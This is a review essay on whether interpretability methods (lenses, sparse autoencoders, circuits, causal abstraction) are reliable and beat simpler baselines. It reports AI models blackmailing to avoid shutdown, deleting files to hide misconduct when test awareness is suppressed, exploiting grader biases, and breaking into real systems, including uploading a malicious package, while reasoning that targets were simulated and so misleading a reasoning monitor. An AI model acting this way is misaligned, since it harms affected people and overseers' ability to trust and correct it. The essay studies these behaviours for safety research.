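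In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's paper on the method, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at a middle layer and "seven" at a later one, though the model wrote neither. In another test, the model silently chose a sport. The lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model reported rugby.

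The researchers then tested whether these directions are special. They recorded the activation pattern for a concept and split it into a combination of at most 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation, and a remainder. They made both parts equally strong and used each to try to change which item the model said it had chosen. The lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

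This is stronger evidence than a readable label because the experiment could easily have shown that the rest of the pattern worked just as well. Outside researchers have also reproduced several of the paper's experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

But lens directions cover only some of what a model does. Claude can still write fluently when researchers suppress them, although it gets worse at complex reasoning. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens until the researchers asked for the part of speech, so the model had used the property without putting it into a form the lens could read. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. When it does work, it can show that "nine" is present but not how the model got there by squaring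 three.

Anthropic announced the lens on 6 July 2026, and two revised versions followed by October. The R-lens changed how researchers trace effects back through the layers. Anthropic's J++ lens builds on the R-lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

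### New units or better instruments?

The J++ lens is an ordinary improvement to an instrument. Researchers use it to find the same thing as the first lens, and they can compare the two on problems where they know the intermediate step. Fixing shrinkage in sparse autoencoders was a similar improvement.

Absorption is a deeper problem, because an autoencoder that absorbs features is doing what its objective rewards. Researchers who respond by changing the objective, or by studying neurons or weights instead, are changing what they look for, with no shared definition of a real part to guide the choice. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, reached a similar view after trying to explain how circuits compete during training. The question of where one circuit ends had seemed like a detail to fill in later, but it turned out to be the main source of confusion.

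This gap in the foundations need not stop research. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about the field, observes that researchers in post-training (the later stages of training a model) carried on through their own troubles without declaring a crisis. They could do so partly because they can usually measure whether a model has improved. Interpretability researchers can also measure success when they use a feature to complete a task, but they have no such check on the claim that the feature is one of the network's own parts.

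A science does not need a single unit of analysis. Biologists work with genes, proteins and cells because they know a lot about how these relate to each other. Interpretability researchers have begun to make such connections. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons contribute, and the lens paper explains how to express an autoencoder feature as a combination of lens directions. A reliable way to translate between units would help a textbook more than agreement on any one of them.

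Some of the disagreements can be tested. Superposition implies that in a network with too few neurons, unrelated features will share neurons, provided the features are sparse. Cammarata expects each neuron to cover a broader range of meanings that are still related. Researchers could train the same language model at several widths and have raters judge the neurons without knowing which model they came from. If unrelated meanings became much more common in the narrower models, that would be strong evidence against Cammarata's view. If they did not, the main reason for using sparse autoencoders would be weaker.

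Choosing among the four units would require testing them under the same conditions. Several teams could study the same behaviour in the same large model, with equal limits on the number of parts they could name and the length of their descriptions. Each team would predict how particular edits would affect the model's output on new prompts before making them. They would then repeat the analysis with a different seed, if their method uses one, and on a copy of the model with random weights. The preferred unit would be the one whose analysis gave the best predictions, produced the same results each time and found no such mechanism in the random copy. The ranking might depend on the behaviour. For example, lens directions might do best on reasoning in words and neurons on grammar, in which case it would be useful to teach when to use each unit.

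## Is there an agreed test of a good explanation?

Researchers need a way to score explanations before they can settle whether neurons or lens directions give better ones. Most agree that someone who understands a network should be able to predict what happens when they change part of it. They disagree about which changes to make, and recent work shows that explanations can do very well on the usual scores and still be wrong.

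### Two features called "green"

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most and the output words it makes more likely. In May 2026 Anthropic described two features of a model that look alike by both measures but affect its answers differently. Both are active when the model reads the question "What is the color of grass?" or code about the colour green, and both make green-related words more likely. When researchers suppressed one of them, the model's answer to the question changed from "Green" to "Red", but when they suppressed the other, the answer stayed the same.

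The feature that changed the answer connects to features later in the model for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other connects to later features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green" was true of both features but left out what the model uses each one for.

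The team then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing just one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, and the team scored the rankings by

normalised rank = (position of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and putting the right feature second out of four scores 1/3. Random rankings would average 0.5.

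| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Inputs that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those inputs and the output words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those inputs and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating inputs, the rankings were barely better than random. Anthropic chose features that looked alike, so this doesn't show that most labels are useless, and the team asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. But auditors can also face a choice between similar-looking features. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a chance to blackmail someone who was going to shut it down, and the team strengthened several features related to desperation. Only one led the model to blackmail, and it was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

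### Scoring a circuit

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers usually replace the activations of everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. They may also replace the circuit itself and see how much disappears. Barez and colleagues give a formula for each. If M is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, then

sufficiency = M(everything outside the circuit replaced) / M(normal network)

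necessity = 1 − M(circuit replaced) / M(normal network)

Both scores depend on the replacement values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a tiny network that makes this easy to see. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1, so the network always outputs X. Suppose that X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that someone proposes a circuit containing only A. Testing the circuit means replacing B:

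| Value given to B | Correct outputs | Share of the network's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B's value on another random input | 75% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 0% |

When B is set to 0, A alone determines the output, but when B is set to 1, the output is 1 regardless of A. The circuit and the network are the same in both cases, yet the circuit's score falls from perfect to worthless. Researchers also have to choose a replacement value whenever they ablate or patch part of a real network.

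A also shows why one score is not enough. If someone sets A to 0, B still copies the input and accuracy stays at 100%. So A has a necessity of 0, even though it is fully sufficient when B is 0.

Wang and colleagues used two further criteria for their indirect-object circuit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, restate. Let F be the score, C the circuit, N the whole network, and C∖K the circuit with a set of parts K removed. A circuit is *complete* if

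|F(C∖K) − F(N∖K)|

is small for every K inside the circuit. In other words, the same damage should hurt the circuit and the network equally. A circuit is *minimal* if, for every part v, there is some set K of its other parts for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Each part then has to matter at least when certain others are missing.

Suppose we remove a part of the tiny network by setting it to 0. The circuit containing only A is then incomplete, because without A it performs at chance, while the whole network without A is still always right. The circuit containing both A and B is complete and minimal. B belongs in it because B matters once A is removed, and a backup attention head can belong in a circuit for the same reason. However, researchers can test only some of the possible choices of K, since the indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million choices.

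All these criteria compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and distinguish it from "explanatory faithfulness", where each step of the explanation also matches the network's activations at that stage. People who want to know how a network works need explanatory faithfulness. To test for it, they have to specify which activations correspond to which step.

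### Matching changes in an algorithm to changes in a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of that correspondence. It treats an algorithm as a correct description of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate steps:

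P = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0

Q = 1 if the second pair matches, otherwise 0

answer = "yes" if P = Q

For two circles followed by a square and a triangle, P is 1, Q is 0 and the answer is "no". Researchers can replace Q with its value from an input whose second pair matches, which changes Q to 1 and the algorithm's answer to "yes". They then make the same swap in the network, replacing the activations that supposedly hold Q with those from the other input. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", it is the same as the algorithm's for this swap. The share of swaps for which the two answers are the same is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

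The general condition for a perfect match is

τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

Trained networks seldom store a variable like Q in its own set of neurons. When Geiger and others studied a network trained on the matching task, they could not pair the algorithm's steps with separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activations, that is, describing the same points with new axes. Researchers now usually use training to find the rotation. This makes the method much more useful, but it also raises the question of how much researchers should be allowed to transform the activations before comparing them with the algorithm.

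### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

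The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits inside it that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 valid ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons. They also started from algorithms and searched the network for them. They tested only two and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

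Three papers look for the same problem in language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found differently structured circuits that carry out the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. If that were always so, the choice between circuits would matter little, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so the ambiguity seems to depend partly on the behaviour.

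### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be more complicated than a rotation, any algorithm for a task will perfectly match any network that performs it under some translation. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm.

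These conditions are fairly mild. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can carry out the algorithm itself. Similarly, someone could "translate" a page of random letters into *Hamlet* by using a codebook that contains the play.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights against an algorithm for the indirect-object task that notes the order in which the two names reappear, and reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. On the matching task, the intermediate steps had seemed easier to find in early layers than in the last one when the translations were rotations. With complicated translations, every layer gave a nearly perfect match. A perfect score therefore does not necessarily show that a network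 uses an algorithm, or where in the network it does so.

### Replies to the limits

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program. In reply, they distinguish *implementing* an algorithm from being well *explained* by it. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very strange translation, since the translation still lets people control the network in the cases it covers. In their view, a good explanation must also predict new cases. For example, a child who really solves the matching task by the algorithm above should also succeed when arrows replace the shapes.

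There is some evidence that explanations can pass this test. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, who located the variables that a model used for tasks such as judging whether a price lay between two numbers. Those variables helped them predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the task changed, for instance when the price was in Turkish lira.

Sutter and colleagues also think generalisation should play a central part. In one experiment, they tested the translation on names that were not in its training data, and its accuracy was low. But their complicated translations did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the test cases have to differ from the training cases in some important way.

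Another response is to allow only rotations and other linear translations. The theorem then no longer applies, and in Sutter's experiments the accuracy of linear translations roughly tracked the model's improvement during training. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear translations can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the expected variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The restriction also excludes any information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

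*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing explanations against more kinds of change. In the tiny network with A and B, setting B to 1 forces the output to 1, which an explanation that mentions only A cannot predict. An explanation that mentions only B fails when A is set to 1, so only the explanation with both parts passes. This works because the network is small enough to see which changes will distinguish the candidate explanations. Finding those changes in a large network is an unsolved problem.

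The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. As a safeguard, the paper recommends running every method on randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

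With 20 randomised copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In an experiment on the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the words themselves.

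Some people think an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This comparison is reassuring only if rival explanations of a model also agree about the effects of the changes people want to make. If a model can produce an unwanted behaviour through either A or B, someone who knew only about A might delete it, and the behaviour would continue through B.

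### Benchmarks and checklists

Researchers who use the same benchmark at least run the same test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, has standard tasks for scoring circuits and measuring how well a method locates an algorithm's variables. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on how accurately they rebuild activations and on practical tasks, such as removing gender bias. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate the features of a given concept, and AxBench tests whether a method can steer a model towards a chosen concept.

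Researchers outside the original teams use some of these benchmarks. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on MIB, though only a few teams entered, and developers of new sparse autoencoders often report SAEBench scores. The benchmarks make methods easier to compare, but their designers still had to choose how to replace activations. If everyone sets B to 0, everyone will agree that A is a perfect circuit, but their agreement doesn't show that 0 was the right choice.

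Barez and colleagues want researchers to report several kinds of evidence together:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a part's importance score matches the effect of changing it | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the chosen parts account for | Share of performance recovered |
| Stability | Whether findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases | Overlap between features found with different seeds |
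| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Necessity and sufficiency |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Improvement in people's predictions about the model |

They also ask for comparisons with simple baselines, such as a random set with the same number of parts, which would catch many weak results. The framework is so new that other groups have had little time to try it. Barez and colleagues warn that measuring all five dimensions may be impractical in large studies and that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones.

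The survey also defines "completeness" differently from Wang and colleagues. With B set to 0, a circuit containing only A recovers all of the tiny network's performance, so it is complete in the survey's sense. It is incomplete in the older sense, because removing A breaks the circuit but not the network. Two papers could therefore correctly report opposite conclusions about whether the same circuit is complete.

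Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the philosophy of science instead. Their list of "explanatory virtues" includes Kuhn's five (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and several from other traditions. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that people cannot easily adjust it to fit awkward results. Sparse autoencoders are suspect by this standard because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. Circuits do well on accuracy but poorly on scope, because researchers rarely explain how the circuits for different tasks fit together.

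The most promising method on their list is the compact proof, the kind of accuracy guarantee that Wu and colleagues used to compare explanations of group multiplication. It tests accuracy and simplicity together, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

Researchers who value simplicity may still disagree about what it is. It could mean having few parts, a short description or a short computer program that outputs the explanation, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and others found that scoring a sparse autoencoder by the length of its description, instead of by the number of active features, helped prevent unwanted feature splitting. But no measure of simplicity can choose between A and B in the tiny network, because they are identical. Barez and colleagues describe the virtues framework as largely conceptual so far.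 It may be more useful for finding weaknesses in a method than for producing a score.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by studying a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording, for example, tried neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, as it ran three video games.

When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that only one of the games needed. The experiment correctly identified parts that mattered, but calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would have been wrong, because a single transistor takes part in simple operations that aren't specific to any game. Calling both of Anthropic's features simply "green" would be a similar mistake.

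The study is a useful warning about methods, but it is less useful for predicting which ones will work on neural networks. People designed the chip in modules, while training may produce a much less orderly system. Interpretability researchers can also make more precise changes than removing a transistor, such as swapping in an activation from another input. Passing a test on a designed system would still be useful evidence for a method, and anyone proposing a method that fails such a test should explain why it would do better on a trained system.

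Models with planted goals are closer to the systems auditors care about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated system that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its internals or training data, did not.

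This is a realistic test because the teams had to form their own hypotheses and there was a right answer. But the successful teams could use training data and conversations as well as the model's internals, so their success does not measure interpretability alone. Google DeepMind similarly objected that a clever text search could solve parts of the exercise. Anthropic's later audits with trained explainers give a better comparison because other auditors attempted the same task with different tools. Future audits should include models with no planted goal, to measure how often investigators mistakenly report one.

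### How much researchers agree

Researchers agree most about what to avoid. Groups with different methods and aims warn against treating a readable label as proof that an explanation is correct, inferring that a network uses information just because a probe can find it, and leaving out random baselines.

Researchers agree less about what to measure. Almost everyone wants evidence from interventions, and both sides of the argument over causal abstraction want explanations to work on new cases. But some researchers care whether an explanation matches the network's intermediate steps, while others only need it to allow reliable prediction or control. The survey includes usefulness to people in its criteria for a good explanation, but the criteria for circuits do not.

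There is almost no agreement about what score is enough. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. The 2026 study of circuit size in ordinary and adversarially trained models disregarded circuits below 85% faithfulness. A typical circuit would fail a similar cut-off for explained variation, though the two measures are not identical.

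The right pass mark for an explanation probably depends on its use. A circuit that explains 80% of a behaviour could be enough for someone choosing where to edit a model, because they can check afterwards whether the edit worked. It would not be enough for an auditor who has to rule out a mechanism for deception.

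## Do the methods beat simpler ones?

Researchers who disagree about what a faithfulness score means can still agree on which of two detectors caught more harmful requests. They can therefore test an interpretability method against a simpler one without first settling what an explanation is. The method is worth teaching if it performs better, even if its theory turns out to be wrong. If it performs worse, it may still describe something real in the network, but it is a poor choice of standard tool for that task.

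Tests against simpler methods were rare before 2025. Developers of sparse autoencoders mostly competed on how accurately and sparsely their autoencoders could reconstruct activations. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on this and now thinks it would have learned faster from practical tasks. Its autoencoders' reconstruction errors were shrinking, but nobody knew how small the errors had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

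### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Before its 2025 study of harmful prompts, Google DeepMind predicted that autoencoders would help with probing, but the study found this mostly false. There was good reason for the prediction. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so with little data it may fit accidents of the training examples. A probe limited to a few features, each standing for a recognisable concept, seemed likely to make fewer such mistakes and cope better with unfamiliar data.

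Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had already reported a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging from a headline whether the story ran on the front page, and trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, the usual choice for a simple probe.

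They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. To imitate how someone would choose a probe for real work, they tried every method, kept the one that did best on a validation set and used it on new data, both with and without the autoencoder probes among the options.

This procedure is fair because adding a worse method can lower the final score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on new data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. Adding the autoencoder probe lowers the final score from 0.88 to 0.86, because researchers choose it for a higher validation score that was due to luck. If they chose the method by its score on the new data instead, adding an option could never lower the final score, even if the option was useless.

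| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Nothing | Slightly worse overall, though they won validation on 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
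| New kinds of data | 8 tasks with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

The altered examples included sentences in another language and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Readable features helped explain some of the failures. One probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, which a language model labelled. One label described mentions of living rooms, but another described objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024. The researchers also used features to find mislabelled examples and accidental correlations, but then got similar results with simple methods.

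Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, was also an author of this study, so the two negative results are not fully independent. The methods that did worse added a step, translating activations into a dictionary of features. The probes that outperformed them also use activations, so the results are not evidence against using activations in general.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (f), following the instruction (i) and including the concept (c). The overall score is

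score = 3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

and counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A good answer that never mentions baseball scores 0, and so does one that mentions baseball constantly and ignores the instruction.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than strengthening an autoencoder feature, and it also beat LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders, partly because it relied on poor labels for their features. They made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject. If a feature was active on posts tagged "baseball" and inactive on others, they labelled it "baseball". They also screened features for their likely effect on the output and chose a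 separate steering strength for each.

Features chosen this way did almost as well as LoRA, but prompting did better. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train models to follow instructions, but the unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants text about baseball.

Their result shows that some autoencoder features are much better for steering than the original benchmark implied. It doesn't show that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs, because they kept only the best matches between features and tags. They also needed thousands of tagged posts, and someone with that much labelled data could compute an ordinary steering vector instead.

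### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its tests

Prompting is less useful when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model has little reason to believe a prompt that says otherwise. Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in none, but in more than 80% Sonnet 4.5 said that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

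Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this awareness. They took ten from sparse autoencoders, including a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on such tests during training. They made four more from pairs of short prompts, such as

v = activation on "The following is a fictional scenario." − activation on "The following is a real scenario."

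They then subtracted a multiple of one direction at a time from the model's activations at every token. All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With most of them, the model misbehaved 0% to 5% of the time, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength. The model mentioned testing somewhat less but never misbehaved, so disturbing the activations was not enough to cause misbehaviour.

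In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing the company's secret techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, and the model could delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused, but with one of the prompt-pair directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

Google DeepMind overstates the result when it describes the experiment as revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. The figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to produce large effects without making the model incoherent. Even if this were the only result, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Anthropic also acknowledges that suppressing a direction may have damaged the model's reasoning, or that some directions may have combined test awareness with ethics.

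The effect also varied between tests. When researchers suppressed the same kinds of direction in a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic reasonably concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had genuinely improved, but that its perfect score depended partly on recognising the test.

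The researchers learned this without understanding how test awareness affects behaviour. Google DeepMind says that the model chose the ethical action in order to pass the test. The system card includes a more innocent possibility, that noticing a test reminds the model of its principles. Both explanations are consistent with the steering results. Anthropic also checked whether four of the autoencoder features could predict misbehaviour without steering. In 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model, they did only slightly better than chance.

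Google DeepMind also points out that the best result came from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on autoencoders. But autoencoders had helped the researchers notice that test-related features grew stronger during training. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature was also one of two interventions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

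A simpler technique gave a similar warning without using activations. At each word, the researchers compared the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and an older model gave to possible next words, then exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

With α = 1, the amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and did so sooner. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 might sometimes suspect a test without saying so, but the researchers needed steering to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

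One remaining problem is telling whether steering removes a model's awareness that it is being tested or changes its behaviour in some other way. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project with models trained to act differently when tested. Researchers already know how such a model behaves outside tests, so they can check whether steering produces the same behaviour during tests.

### Investigating real incidents

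In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. Investigators used several methods to check whether the model actually believed this.

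| Method | Uses activations? | Finding about Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Show other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately | No | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems; during the incident, the model said so at about 1% of steps |
| Rerun a decision with clearer signs that the target is real | No | Runs that said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% still went ahead |
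| Ask the model about possible harm, sometimes in a "private" note | No | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time in private notes and 13% otherwise |
| Template lens | Yes | Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing a simulation, and 8.2% in comparison text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes | For 19% of the 234 steps that mentioned a simulation, its explanation suggested the target was real |

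The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. Its readings and those of the natural language autoencoder suggested doubts that the model had not written down, so reading the transcript could not have revealed them.

Investigators checked these findings by comparing the lens readings with similar text and excluding explanations that might only be repeating doubts in the written reasoning. They also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to their questions, counting a sign only if it appeared in at least three of five repeated explanations. They found such signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). In a different incident, involving an unreleased research model, they found them in 10 of 210 answers where the model carried on, but in none where it stopped.

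These checks reduce the risk of reading too much into noise, but they can't establish what the model believed. A description such as "building a justification" might summarise an answer that argues for continuing. Anthropic called the findings from activations inconclusive on their own and said it most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

In a separate case, experiments that did not use the model's activations already provided most of the evidence that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning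 and asked it questions. They found that it often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

In these investigations, internal methods mainly supported conclusions that investigators could reach in other ways. They also did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

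### What the comparisons leave out

Probing and steering tests start with a concept already chosen. Supporters of autoencoders reply that autoencoders are most useful for suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind largely agrees. It credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to reveal hidden goals and unwritten plans. Google DeepMind advises researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset and study the concept directly.

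This is a good reason to judge exploratory tools by the hypotheses they suggest, and researchers can test how well a tool does this. Two groups could investigate the same model for the same amount of time, one with an autoencoder and the other with only transcripts. The better tool would be the one that led to more hypotheses that held up in an independent experiment. Audits of models with planted goals come close to this design if one group works without internal methods.

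Another objection is that simple comparisons favour methods people have already spent years improving. Jørgensen and Hansen's better labels show how much a newer method's score can depend on how people use it. An engineer in the late 1930s could likewise have found early jet engines disappointing next to the best propellers. This is a reason to keep researching a method that loses these comparisons, but not to teach it as standard before it wins them.

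The best argument for internal methods is that the alternatives, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may get worse. In July 2026, after reading the models' reasoning, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. An automated monitor that read the reasoning flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

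Even here, a simple change to the monitor fixed much of the problem without using activations. Rerunning decisions with altered evidence also doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning being honest. Internal methods would become much more important if models stopped writing out their reasoning and also recognised these reruns as tests. Sonnet 4.5's test results suggest that such recognition is already a problem. Researchers should compare internal and outside methods now, while outside methods still work well enough to check the internal ones.

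### Ready for routine use

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 system card recommended making analysis of a model's internals a standard part of safety assessments before release. The company's later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview also included such analyses, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary. Whether other developers should adopt them depends on the job:

| Job | What is ready | Known errors |
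|---|---|---|
| Detecting a well-defined type of request or action | Simple probes, tested on the model and data where people will use them | Anthropic's probe-based cyber classifiers flagged over 40% of turns in three real attacks, but the assessment gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary use |
| Adding a concept to a model's answers | Prompting, with steering as a fallback | Autoencoder features still score below prompting on AxBench |
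| Checking whether test awareness improves a safety score | Steering with random controls, alongside more realistic tests | Ten random controls caused no misbehaviour, but the error in the estimated rate is unknown |
| Suggesting what auditors should investigate | Autoencoders and trained explainers, followed by an experiment | In Anthropic's test, auditors with a trained explainer missed the planted motivation in 85% to 88% of attempts |
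| Ruling out a hidden aim | Nothing yet | Nobody knows how often a clean result is wrong |

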